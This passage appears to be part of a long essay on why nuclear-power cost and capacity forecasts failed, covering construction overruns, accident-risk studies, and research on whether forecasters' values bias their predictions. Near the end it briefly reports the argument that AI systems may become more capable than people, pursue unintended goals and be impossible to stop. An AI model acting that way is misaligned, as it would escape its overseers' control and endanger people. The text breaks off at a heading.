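The first large commercial reactors seemed cheap because their makers sold them at a loss. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt, without a federal subsidy, which made it cheaper than coal. Utilities bought 13 plants on such terms before mid-1966, when General Electric stopped offering them. Montgomery and Quirk warn that the prices utilities reported for these plants are almost useless as a baseline for measuring later cost increases, because they were far below what the manufacturers spent.

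The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) avoided most of this problem by studying 75 plants on which construction began between 1966 and 1977. The average real cost, including interest, rose from about $700 per kilowatt (in 1982 dollars) for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75.

The Congressional Budget Office later used the EIA's data to compare utilities' first estimates with what the plants cost, leaving out interest and general inflation:

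| Construction began | Plants | Final cost as a multiple of the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 2.7 |

The underestimates in the first row are understandable, since nobody had built such large reactors before. Those in the later rows are harder to excuse. Utilities raised their estimates over the decade, but costs rose faster, as WISE International's *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs* also points out from an anti-nuclear point of view. The utilities that started building in 1974 had several years of rising costs to learn from, but their actual costs were still almost four times their estimates.

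Individual plants could do worse, as Shoreham on Long Island did. By 1980 it was expected to cost at least five times its first estimate, according to NRRI (1980), a research institute for utility regulators. By 1985 its owner had spent 12 years and $4.2 billion on it. It never entered commercial service because state and local officials would not accept the plans for evacuating the area, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close it.

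Coal plants became more expensive too, partly because they needed equipment to clean their smoke. Because its fuel is cheaper, a reactor can cost 20% to 40% more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same price, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). In TVA's 1966 comparison, the two cost almost the same to build. From plants finished in 1971 to those due in the 1980s, the real cost of reactors rose more than fivefold, and that of coal plants about threefold. If both had started at the same cost, reactors would have ended up costing at least 67% more, well above what their cheaper fuel could offset. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that utilities had been sensible to cancel reactors.

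### Regulation, technology or management

People in the industry have often blamed regulators and protesters for rising costs. Montgomery and Quirk partly agree. They attribute most of the cost increases before 1970 to a sudden wave of orders that overwhelmed builders, equipment suppliers and the licensing office. They think the main cause after 1970 was the changes that opponents won in the licensing process, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. But they based this conclusion on a history of the industry because they thought the data were too poor for a statistical test.

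The EIA's figures attribute about three-quarters of the cost increase to the labour, materials, equipment and land that went into each plant, and the rest to interest, longer construction and prices that rose along the way. This does not fit well with the argument that costs rose because hearings delayed the plants and interest mounted up. Rules could still be responsible for much of the larger part, because a new safety standard may require more concrete and pipes, or make workers tear out what they have just built. The EIA could not measure how many regulations applied to a plant, so it could not separate their effects from those of poor management.

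The same federal regulator oversaw all American reactors, yet the costs of plants built in the same year varied severalfold. National rules alone cannot explain that variation, though differences in site and design may explain some of it. The EIA found that utilities acting as their own construction managers had lower costs, and that their costs fell as they gained experience. Many other utilities relied on contractors whose roles changed from one project to the next, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*.

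Technology affected the cost of nuclear power mainly through reactor size. Supporters had expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt, and the EIA found that they did when it compared plants that took equally long to build. But larger plants took longer to build, and the extra time added more to the cost than the larger size saved.

France is a test of whether stable rules and standard designs are enough to bring costs down. It had one utility, EDF, one reactor manufacturer, a few standard designs and little outside interference. In 2010 Arnulf Grubler, an energy researcher in Austria, estimated that the real cost per kilowatt had more than tripled from the first reactors of the French programme to the last, but he had to infer this from EDF's annual investment. When the French national audit office published costs plant by plant in 2012, the rise was much smaller, with the most expensive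 plant costing about twice as much per kilowatt as the cheapest. Even so, experience did not bring the lower costs that supporters had expected.

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, of the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, published costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. South Korea, where costs fell steadily, was the exception that attracted the most attention. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* attributes the decline to the country's use of imported, proven designs, which let it skip the demonstration stage, and to having a single utility design, build and run all its plants.

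Grubler and two colleagues replied that the Korean figures came from the industry and that nobody had independently checked them. They also objected to the use of overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it in a night and pay no interest. Suppose two plants each have an overnight cost of $5 billion. One owner spends $1 billion a year for five years, and the other spends $500 million a year for ten. At 5% interest, the first owes about $5.5 billion on completion and the second about $6.3 billion. Overnight cost therefore leaves out much of the cost of delay. Lovering and her colleagues answered that they wanted to compare construction itself, without each country's interest rates. That is a good reason to use overnight cost when studying what drives construction costs, but a utility deciding whether to order a reactor needs to know the total cost, including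 interest.

More recent research found that over half of the American cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers on site. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only some of that. At recent plants, workers have taken up to 13 times as long to do a job as the industry expected.

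The evidence does not support a single cause for rising reactor costs. Regulation probably explains a good deal of the sharp rise in American costs in the 1970s, since new rules took effect when plants were half built. Management better explains why some utilities met the same rules at a fraction of the cost of others. The Korean record, if accurate, also points to management, because the same basic technology became cheaper there. The claim that reactors must always become more expensive has the weakest support, though the hope that they would automatically become cheaper is no better supported.

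### How Lovins did

Lovins's forecast of total energy use was one of the best of its time. Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey compared energy forecasts from the 1970s and found that only his came close to actual use in 2000, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. His upper figure of 95 quads was about 4% too low, while the average of conventional forecasts made before the embargo was 94% too high.

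His forecast of where the energy would come from was much less accurate. His chart gave soft technologies about a third of the total in 2000. All renewable sources together supplied about 6%, most of it from large dams and from burning wood and waste, and very little from solar and wind. Fossil fuels still supplied about 85%.

These results make it hard to say that his path was vindicated. The country became more efficient, largely because oil shocks made energy expensive, but it did not move rapidly to renewables. His defenders can fairly reply that a scenario does not fail when nobody follows it, but then they cannot count its accurate total for energy use as a successful forecast. The later part of the path was wrong in any case, since energy use was supposed to fall to 75 quads by 2025 but was still around 95.

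His remark in 1977 that American nuclear power was "dead" holds up better. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, and for more than thirty years afterwards they started building no reactors that they later finished. Existing projects roughly doubled the country's nuclear capacity after he spoke, but he had allowed for that by comparing the industry to a dying brontosaurus. He was also right about the main reason, which was that reactors cost too much.

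### The risk of a melted core

The most detailed official forecast of accidents was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His team listed ways in which pumps, valves and operators could fail, estimated the probability of each failure, and multiplied the probabilities along each chain of events. They estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought most meltdowns would kill few people or none, because the containment would usually hold back the radioactive material.

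An independent review in 1978 found the study's method useful but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island.

In Lanouette's account of the Three Mile Island accident, the main cooling pumps stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left two valves shut two days earlier, so no water got through. Another valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency system then came on as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and shut it down. Investigators later found that about half the core had melted. The containment held, and very little radioactive material escaped.

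American power reactors had by then run for fewer than 500 reactor-years in total (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At the study's estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one so soon was about 2.5%. The meltdown counted against the study's estimate, but it was a single event, and American reactors have since run for about 4,000 more reactor-years without another. Over the whole record, the estimate implies roughly a 20% chance of at least one meltdown.

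Worldwide, power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies one severe accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986, and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. At Fukushima, a tsunami cut the power to the cooling pumps and three cores melted. If the estimate were right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The true risk was probably several times higher than Rasmussen's team thought, though three accidents are too few to say by how much. The study also covered only American designs, so the comparison is a little unfair. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type that could surge in power when it lost cooling water, and it had no full containment.

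Fukushima exposed a more general weakness in the method. Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures gives the right risk only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose each of three cooling systems has a one in 100 chance of failing when it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if a flood knocks out all three in one case in 1,000, the risk is about a thousand times higher. The study considered some shared causes, but critics were right that no one could be confident it had found them all.

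### Deaths and weapons

Many opponents cited a 1957 study for the AEC, which estimated that the worst accident at a reactor near a city might kill 3,400 people. Chernobyl was on that scale or larger. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and in 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most heavily exposed people. Estimates for the whole of Europe reach tens of thousands, though they assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses. The Japanese government has attributed one death from the Fukushima accident to radiation, while the evacuation contributed to more than 2,000.

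Opponents were therefore right that a reactor could cause a disaster and that authorities would not always prevent one. Those who expected mass deaths at American plants were wrong. They also rarely considered what utilities would burn instead of uranium. In 2023 Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated that fine particles from American coal plants had contributed to 460,000 deaths among people aged 65 and over between 1999 and 2020, far more than any mainstream estimate of deaths from all nuclear accidents combined. Lovins wanted to phase out coal as well, so the comparison counts less against him than against opponents who were content for coal plants to replace reactors.

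Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Nine countries have them today, while about 30 have power reactors. None of the nine relied on an ordinary commercial power station for its first bomb, but civilian technology helped some of them. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and Pakistan's programme drew on enrichment designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from a European company making reactor fuel.

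The strongest of these fears remain untested because the supporters' forecasts failed. Opponents worried about a world of several thousand reactors, many of them breeders. Congress stopped funding the main American breeder in 1983, and breeders are still rare everywhere. At the accident rate seen so far, the 3,600 large reactors implied by the 1975 forecast would have had a severe accident about every two years. Builders might have made the reactors safer over time, but there have been few accidents partly because they built so few reactors.

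### The projections of today

In 2025, the IAEA projected that world nuclear capacity would reach between 561 and 992 GWe in 2050, up from 377 GWe at the end of 2024. The upper figure requires growth of about 3.8% a year, which is far below the 16% that the agency's economists assumed in 1975 but well above the industry's recent rate. World capacity has grown by less than 10% in total since 2000. About 60 reactors were under construction at the end of 2024, nearly half of them in China.

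The United States has a bolder target. In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of raising capacity from about 100 GWe to 400 GWe by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Adding 300 GWe in 25 years means an average of 12 GWe a year, not counting replacements for old plants. Utilities brought 9.5 GWe into service in 1974, when the first great wave of orders was reaching completion, according to Montgomery and Quirk. The most recent large reactors, two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost roughly $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion, an overrun well within the range of those in the 1970s.

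Three old assumptions have returned. One is that government plans are a fair guide to what will be built. The IAEA's low case guards against this by assuming few policy changes, but its high case depends on countries carrying out their announced plans. In 1980 Krymm and Charpentier also based their long-term figures on "stated and constantly revised national objectives", which governments continued to revise downwards.

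Another is that costs will fall as more reactors are built. Many plans rely on small modular reactors, which factories would make in series. By the old rule of thumb that cost rises with the 0.7 power of size, a 300-megawatt reactor costs about 44% more per kilowatt than a 1,000-megawatt one. If every doubling of the number built cut costs by 10%, the small reactor would match the large one's cost per kilowatt by about the eleventh unit. That rate is plausible for a factory product of one standard size. But American builders in the 1970s did not achieve savings of that kind, and so few small modular reactors are operating that nobody yet knows whether factories will.

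American utilities are also counting on rapid growth in demand again. Electricity use hardly grew between the late 2000s and 2020, but they now expect data centres, new factories and electric cars to push it up. They are forecasting growth of a few per cent a year rather than 7%, so an error would do less damage. Still, a utility that plans for 3% a year over 15 years and gets 1% will have prepared for about a third more demand than arrives, and a reactor ordered today could easily take most of that time to finish.

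## Whether values caused the errors

American utilities that now forecast rapid growth in electricity demand may be extending a recent trend, or they may want a reason to build power stations. The same doubt applies to the nuclear forecasts of 1972. Nobody can rerun 1972 with planners who had the same evidence but disliked reactors, so any argument that values distorted the forecasts depends on the traces such distortion would have left.

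### What distortion predicts

If a forecaster's values distorted her work, most of her errors should favour the policy she wanted. She should also be slow to change her mind after a miss, and slower with unwelcome evidence than with welcome evidence. Other explanations predict some of the same things:

| Explanation | Who makes the error | What they do after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Values distorted the forecast | Mainly people who want the same policy | Change little, and accept welcome news faster than unwelcome news |
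| They extended a recent trend | Nearly everyone who looks at the same data | Catch up late, whichever way the trend turns |
| Their employer had an interest in the answer | Its staff, whatever their own politics | Change the forecast when the employer's plans change |
| Their method was weak | Everyone who uses that method | Repeat the error until somebody changes the method |
| Chance | Anyone, in either direction | Are as likely to err the other way next time |

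Five of Ehrlich's best-known predictions, from mass starvation in the 1970s to the end of England, were completely wrong, and all five were too gloomy. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be one in 32. But the five were not independent, because they all came from the belief that population would outrun supplies. Someone could hold that belief mistakenly for reasons unrelated to their values. The pattern is good evidence that the errors were not due to chance, but it does not show whether values or a wrong theory caused them.

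The official nuclear forecasts also erred in the direction the forecasters preferred. But much of the error was in total generating capacity, not the nuclear share, and many people with no particular liking for nuclear power made the same mistake. In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Craig, Gadgil and Koomey reviewed forecasts of American energy use made between 1950 and 1980. Most were too high, mainly because forecasters did not foresee how much more efficient the economy could become after the oil embargoes. Enthusiasm for nuclear power is a likelier cause of the error in the nuclear share, although manufacturers had also misled buyers by selling early reactors at a loss.

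Forecasts can err consistently in one direction even when the forecaster has no obvious cause to promote. The EIA reviewed its past projections and found that they had overestimated total American energy use. It explains that the projections assumed laws would not change, but Congress and regulators then tightened efficiency standards, and that the economy grew more slowly than expected after the 2008 financial crisis.

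### Surveys of the two camps

In the late 1970s the British sociologist Stephen Cotgrove surveyed members of environmental groups, industrialists, trade-union officials and the general public, and he reported the results in *Catastrophe or Cornucopia* (1982). The environmentalists expected serious shortages and damage, while the industrialists mostly trusted science and the market to cope. The two groups also disagreed about economic growth, authority at work and whether people should try to master nature. Many of the environmentalists worked outside the market, in teaching, medicine or social work. Cotgrove concluded that each group judged the facts from within a connected set of beliefs and values that made the other side seem unreasonable. *The environmental movement and its critics* describes a similar pattern in the United States, where the two sides disagreed about the severity of the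 crisis and also about society, nature and growth.

These surveys confirm that expectations and values went together, but a survey taken once cannot show which came first. The environmentalists' jobs don't show this either, since people partly choose their jobs to suit their values.

Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued more specifically that some elite groups worried about new technologies partly as a substitute for criticising American society. To test this on nuclear power, they compared surveys of several leadership groups, including scientists and journalists, with press coverage. They concluded that political ideology affected how risky people thought reactors were, and that journalists' politics influenced their reporting, which then gave the public a false picture of what scientists believed. In their earlier poll, nearly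 nine in ten scientists wanted nuclear development to continue. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, likewise report that most scientific experts remained strong supporters while public opposition grew.

The scientists' support is hard to interpret. Supporters of nuclear power could attribute it to knowledge, while opponents could point out that many reactor experts earned their living from reactors. Ideology also seems to have mattered more for legislators than for scientists. In surveys about nuclear waste, it was an important predictor of the risk that legislators perceived, but not of the risk that scientists perceived. *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies* (Plutzer, 1998) notes that several lines of research had treated elite opinion on nuclear energy and genetic engineering as mainly a product of ideology.

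For scientists, training and employment may matter more. In 1993 Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported a survey of about a thousand scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear power than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and people at universities saw more than people in federal or private laboratories. This fits the explanation based on employers, but biologists who study damaged cells might worry about radiation regardless of who employs them.

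### Experiments that assign the stake

An experiment can avoid this problem, because the researcher randomly assigns which outcome each person wants. The economist Guy Mayraz showed volunteers charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. He made some of them "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and the others "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Everyone also earned money for an accurate prediction. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, though both groups had seen the same charts.

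Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) ran a similar test with a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Students read the case file and predicted what the judge would award. Among students who knew their roles beforehand, those representing the plaintiff predicted about $18,500 more than those representing the defendant. The difference was about $7,000 when students learned their roles only after reading. Much of the distortion therefore seems to arise while people read the evidence, as they give more weight to whatever helps their side.

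These are the most direct tests available, and they show that a stake can distort a forecast even when people gain by being accurate. But the stakes were money and a role in a game, which students could drop when the session ended. A lifelong belief about how society should live might have a stronger effect, or a weaker one if the person also takes pride in being right. The difference in the lawsuit was less than a fifth of the sum in dispute. Distortion of that size could have made the nuclear forecasts worse, but it could not have produced most of a twelvefold error.

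### Assumptions inside the models

In *Forecasting*, Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of American population, economic growth, energy, transport and technology. He found that accuracy depended mostly on a forecaster's core assumptions about the trend, such as how many children couples will have, and much less on the method. Given the same assumptions, a simple calculation and an elaborate model usually give similar answers.

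Ascher also noticed that forecasters kept using old assumptions after new data had contradicted them, which he called assumption drag. American demographers of the 1930s, for example, had watched birth rates fall for decades, and in the late 1940s official projections still showed the US population levelling off at around 165 million near the end of the century. It passed that figure in the mid-1950s. Ehrlich wrote after twenty years of rapid growth and expected it to continue, just as birth rates were turning down again. He and the demographers made opposite errors, but both assumed that recent trends would continue. A preference can influence the choice of assumption, as it could for the town engineer choosing between 1% and 2%, but assumption drag can occur without one.

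The closest look at how assumptions determined a particular result came from inside the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War. Its study of the world's energy future took more than seven years, involved about 140 scientists and cost about $6.5 million. The study's leader, Wolf Häfele, had directed West Germany's breeder reactor project. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), presented high and low scenarios for the years to 2030. One widely publicised conclusion implied that the world would have to build a nuclear plant every few days for fifty years.

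Bill Keepin began working with the institute's models in 1981 and was troubled by what he found. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) showed that he could reproduce the scenarios almost exactly from the team's input data, without running the main models. In 1984 he and the sociologist Brian Wynne published the criticism in *Nature*. In a longer article that year, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, Keepin wrote that the input data had "effectively prescribed" several of the principal results.

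Keepin traced the breeder's large role to a 2% cost advantage beginning 25 years in the future. The supply model calculated the cheapest mix of energy sources within limits the team had set. If electricity costs 98 from a breeder and 100 from an ordinary reactor, such a model adds breeders until it reaches a limit. If the breeder's figure rises to 101, the model adds none. Nobody could know costs 25 years ahead to within 2%, least of all for a type of reactor that hardly existed commercially.

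Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. They said the team had used them to keep a large set of numbers consistent across seven regions of the world, and had chosen the inputs after years of earlier research. They agreed that small cost differences could make this kind of model switch from one technology to another. But they found an error in Keepin's claim that nuclear power would vanish from North America by 2030 in the low scenario if it cost 16% more and the region could mine 7% more coal. His calculation had actually raised the coal limit for 2030 by almost 40%.

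When Häfele and Rogner ran the model with the changes Keepin had described, the results still included nuclear power, but its average output in 2030 fell by two-thirds, from 491 GW to 160 GW. Their rerun corrects Keepin but also supports much of his complaint, because a 16% error in cost was far smaller than the overruns at American plants in the 1970s.

They also stated their values more openly than modellers usually do. They wrote that the old controversy over soft and hard energy paths was central to the dispute. They refused to tell the world's poor, who used an average of 0.2 kilowatts each, to expect no more than 0.6 while North Americans used 10. They added, "We do not want to transform or change societies." These values are a decent reason to plan for a large supply of energy, but they give no reason to think that breeders would provide it 2% more cheaply.

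The advantage went to the breeder, a technology that Häfele had spent years developing. His values could explain that, but so could his training or an honest estimate that came out slightly low. Jonathan Koomey, who helped review the old energy forecasts, thinks every forecast contains hidden assumptions and value judgements. Berkeley Lab's *Energy forecasting* quotes his advice that forecasters make them explicit. If the IIASA team had put the 2% in its summary for policymakers, readers could have judged for themselves how much to rely on it.

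### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasters before anyone knew who would be right. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He tracked them for 20 years, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. They made almost 30,000 predictions, inside and outside their own fields.

A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as growth in national output below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that, and the expert gave a probability to each. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated expert's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the expert gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Someone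 who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated and still discriminate badly.

To see whether outlook mattered, Tetlock also asked the experts about their beliefs and grouped the answers into scales. One ran from left to right, and another from idealist to realist. A third, from "doomster" to "boomster", measured optimism about human potential and is fairly close to the dispute between neo-Malthusians and cornucopians. He also measured thinking style, distinguishing "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories.

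The left–right and idealist–realist scales had no significant relation to accuracy, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. The doomster–boomster scale had a weak but statistically significant one. On all of these scales, moderates did somewhat better than people at the extremes. Thinking style had the strongest relation to accuracy, as these combined scores show (the average expert scores zero, and higher is better):

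| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Best statistical models | 0.070 |
| Simple rule that cautiously extends the recent trend | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

The best foxes explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, while the best statistical models averaged 47%.

Values still mattered in combination with thinking style. Political extremists forecast about as well as moderates among foxes, but far worse among hedgehogs. This suggests that strong political views do the most damage to the forecasts of people who apply a single idea to everything. Hedgehogs were also less accurate inside their own fields than outside them, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their idea.

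Hedgehogs held many different ideologies. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock mentions hedgehogs who were libertarians, socialists, and environmental doomsters and boomsters. Their errors therefore went in different directions and partly cancelled out. Collins reports that an average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, and about as good as an average of the foxes' forecasts. Distortion by values and sincere attachment to many different theories would each produce this result, so the scores cannot distinguish between them.

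Most of the questions were about elections, governments and economies over the next few years. Someone could predict those well and still be wrong about the world's food supply in 2000, so the weak result for doomsters and boomsters does not settle the older dispute. But it makes it unlikely that optimism or pessimism alone ruins a forecaster's judgement in general. Overconfidence was much more common. According to Tetlock, when the experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

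### What forecasters did after a miss

Tetlock also measured how much the experts changed their minds. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of a theory that gives a coup a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 80%. If the coup happens, her confidence in her theory should fall by 33 percentage points, to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%. In his data, foxes moved 59% as far as they should have and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, the fox would end up at about 50% and the hedgehog at about 64%.

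Many of the experts excused their misses by saying that the event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that theirs was the safer mistake to make. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, but the hedgehogs still did worse. Hardly anyone excused a rival's failed prediction on the grounds that the event had nearly happened.

Ehrlich used several of these defences. He moved the date of the famines, and after losing the 1980 bet he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. That comparison lets a forecaster dismiss any evidence short of the disaster itself. His treatment of harvests in 1968 is more telling. He took two bad years as the trend but credited much of a good one to the weather. Someone who was only extending trends would not have made that distinction, so this is some of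 the better evidence of distortion in the dispute. It is still not conclusive, because someone already confident in a theory has some reason to doubt data that contradict it.

Simon made fewer large errors. When he expected to lose his bet on timber, he paid four years early, but conceding the bet did little to weaken his general theory. It is more revealing that he refused to grant that the planet sets any limit, partly because he feared how opponents would use the admission. In that case at least, the dispute influenced what he was willing to say in public.

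When the Meadowses and Randers wrote *Beyond the Limits* (1992), they had no failed date to explain, because the decline projected in *The Limits to Growth* was not yet due. They kept the earlier book's three main conclusions and stated them more strongly, arguing that humanity was already using some resources faster than the earth could sustain. Randers later revised his expectations substantially, and in *2052* (2012) he explicitly forecast that world population would peak at about 8.1 billion in the early 2040s. The world had passed that number by 2024. Someone trying to alarm people about population would hardly have chosen such a low figure, so this error counts somewhat against the idea that his fears controlled his numbers.

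During the later 1970s the nuclear agencies often made large revisions to their forecasts for 2000, nearly always downwards. Under a test Nordhaus described in 1987, a forecaster who uses all her information should revise upwards about as often as downwards, because if she can tell that her next revision will be a cut, she should make the cut now. The agencies failed this test badly. Wishful thinking would explain the repeated cuts, but so would the agencies' habit of adding up the plans of utilities and governments, which cancelled reactors one at a time.

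Few forecasters study their old work closely enough to notice such a pattern. In *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain that forecasters rarely do retrospectives, which could show why earlier work succeeded or failed. A planner who never checks old forecasts can repeat a mistake for decades without strongly wanting the forecast to be true.

### Famous failures are a selected sample

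People remember Ehrlich and Strauss because they were so wrong. Suppose 1,000 forecasters estimate next century's food supply, and their errors are random. The ten lowest estimates will probably be much too low. The forecasters who made them will sincerely call for drastic action, and newspapers will quote them. A historian who later studies only those ten will find huge errors, all in the direction that supports the policies those forecasters wanted, even though nobody's wishes influenced the estimates.

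Something like this selection does occur. Better-known experts did slightly worse in Tetlock's study, and he argues that the media prefer confident people with a strong story. That preference would give a demographer who predicted famine more airtime than one who expected food supplies to grow slightly faster than population.

Broader samples would help, but good ones are scarce. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from past forecasts of ten years or more, but many were too vague to score, and it was often hard to find out what had happened even for the precise ones. Few studies could identify what had made some forecasts more accurate. In the version published by Open Philanthropy, he adds that most arguments on the subject just list a few examples that suit the writer.

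Carie Mullins and her colleagues scored forecasts more systematically in 2012 and 2013, using several hundred technology forecasts from published documents. They counted a forecast as correct if the event occurred within 30% of the predicted interval. If a 1970 forecast said a machine would arrive in 1990, any year from 1984 to 1996 counted as correct. Forecasts based on quantitative methods did better than those based on opinion, and forecasts about computers and robots did better than those about other technologies. Albright's experts had also found that the computing forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's list did better than the others.

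Karnofsky (2022) was more encouraged. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, on his blog Cold Takes, he looked at predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often made 50 years or more ahead. He reports that Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%. He thought Asimov's successes the most impressive because they were far from obvious. But the scoring is open to dispute. One reader objected that Heinlein had lost credit for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years; Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in 1961.

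Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing examples that suited an argument. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarises his conclusion that their record was quite bad. His method removes one kind of selection, but a list of well-known people still favours the confident. *Futurism’s Track Record* gives its writer's impression, based on many old predictions, that futurists judged fairly well what would become technically possible, but were often too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the social effects.

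The reviewers didn't ask the forecasters what they wanted, so their reviews can't directly test whether values distorted the forecasts. The reviews do show that forecasts often fail. If half or more of a science-fiction writer's predictions fail when he has no policy to defend, a missed forecast by Ehrlich or the AEC is weak evidence that values caused the error. Stronger evidence would have to come from the sizes and directions of the errors and from how people responded to them.

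### Whether more research would bring agreement

Daniel Sarewitz, a geoscientist turned policy scholar, thinks the search for distorted science is partly a mistake. In "How science makes environmental controversies worse" (2004), he argued that nature is too complicated for any one discipline to describe completely. Each discipline studies part of it with its own methods and standards, which can produce several bodies of science that are sound but incomplete. People with opposing values can each choose the science that supports their position without misusing the evidence, and more research gives every side more to choose from. On genetically modified crops, for example, a plant geneticist may emphasise how precisely breeders can alter a plant, while an ecologist emphasises what the plant may do once it spreads beyond the field.

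Sarewitz uses nuclear waste to show that research can even increase uncertainty. The American government proposed to bury waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the rock seemed extremely dry. For years the usual estimate was that less than a millimetre of water a year reached the depth of the repository. In the 1990s researchers found traces of chlorine-36 from 1950s bomb tests in the tunnel there, which suggested that some water had travelled down within about 50 years. Estimates rose to several millimetres a year, and scientists then argued about the chlorine findings. The research gave both supporters and opponents of the site more evidence.

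His argument fits the failed rematch between Simon and Ehrlich, in which each man had good data on the things he valued. It also weakens the tests for distortion, which compare a forecast with what the same person would otherwise have predicted from the same evidence. If a person's values determine which evidence she looks at, she may reason well from it and still arrive at the forecast she prefers.

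But Sarewitz's argument cannot excuse every failed forecast. No sound discipline in 1968 could have supported Ehrlich's claim that famine was certain whatever anyone did, and several kinds of evidence already suggested otherwise. Disputes over forecasts for a specific date have also narrowed once the date passed. Hardly anyone now claims that hundreds of millions of people starved in the 1970s, or that the United States needed 1,200 GWe of reactors in 2000. Sarewitz could fairly answer that people who agree about those outcomes still disagree about population and nuclear power.

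He recommends that people argue about values openly, through politics, before they ask scientists to settle the matter. Under this approach, the nuclear planners of 1972 would have asked Congress how much it was willing to pay to burn less coal and oil before estimating how many reactors that would take.

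## What the record does and does not say about AI forecasts

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) uses Sarewitz's argument against people who forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone. Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist who was teaching a seminar on forecasting, regards these people as successors to Ehrlich and the MIT team. Other writers compare the AI companies' promises with those of the nuclear industry.

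The warnings reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". The usual argument is that companies may soon build systems far more capable than people, that nobody knows how to make them reliably do what people intend, and that people could not stop one that pursued some other goal.

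### The comparison with Ehrlich

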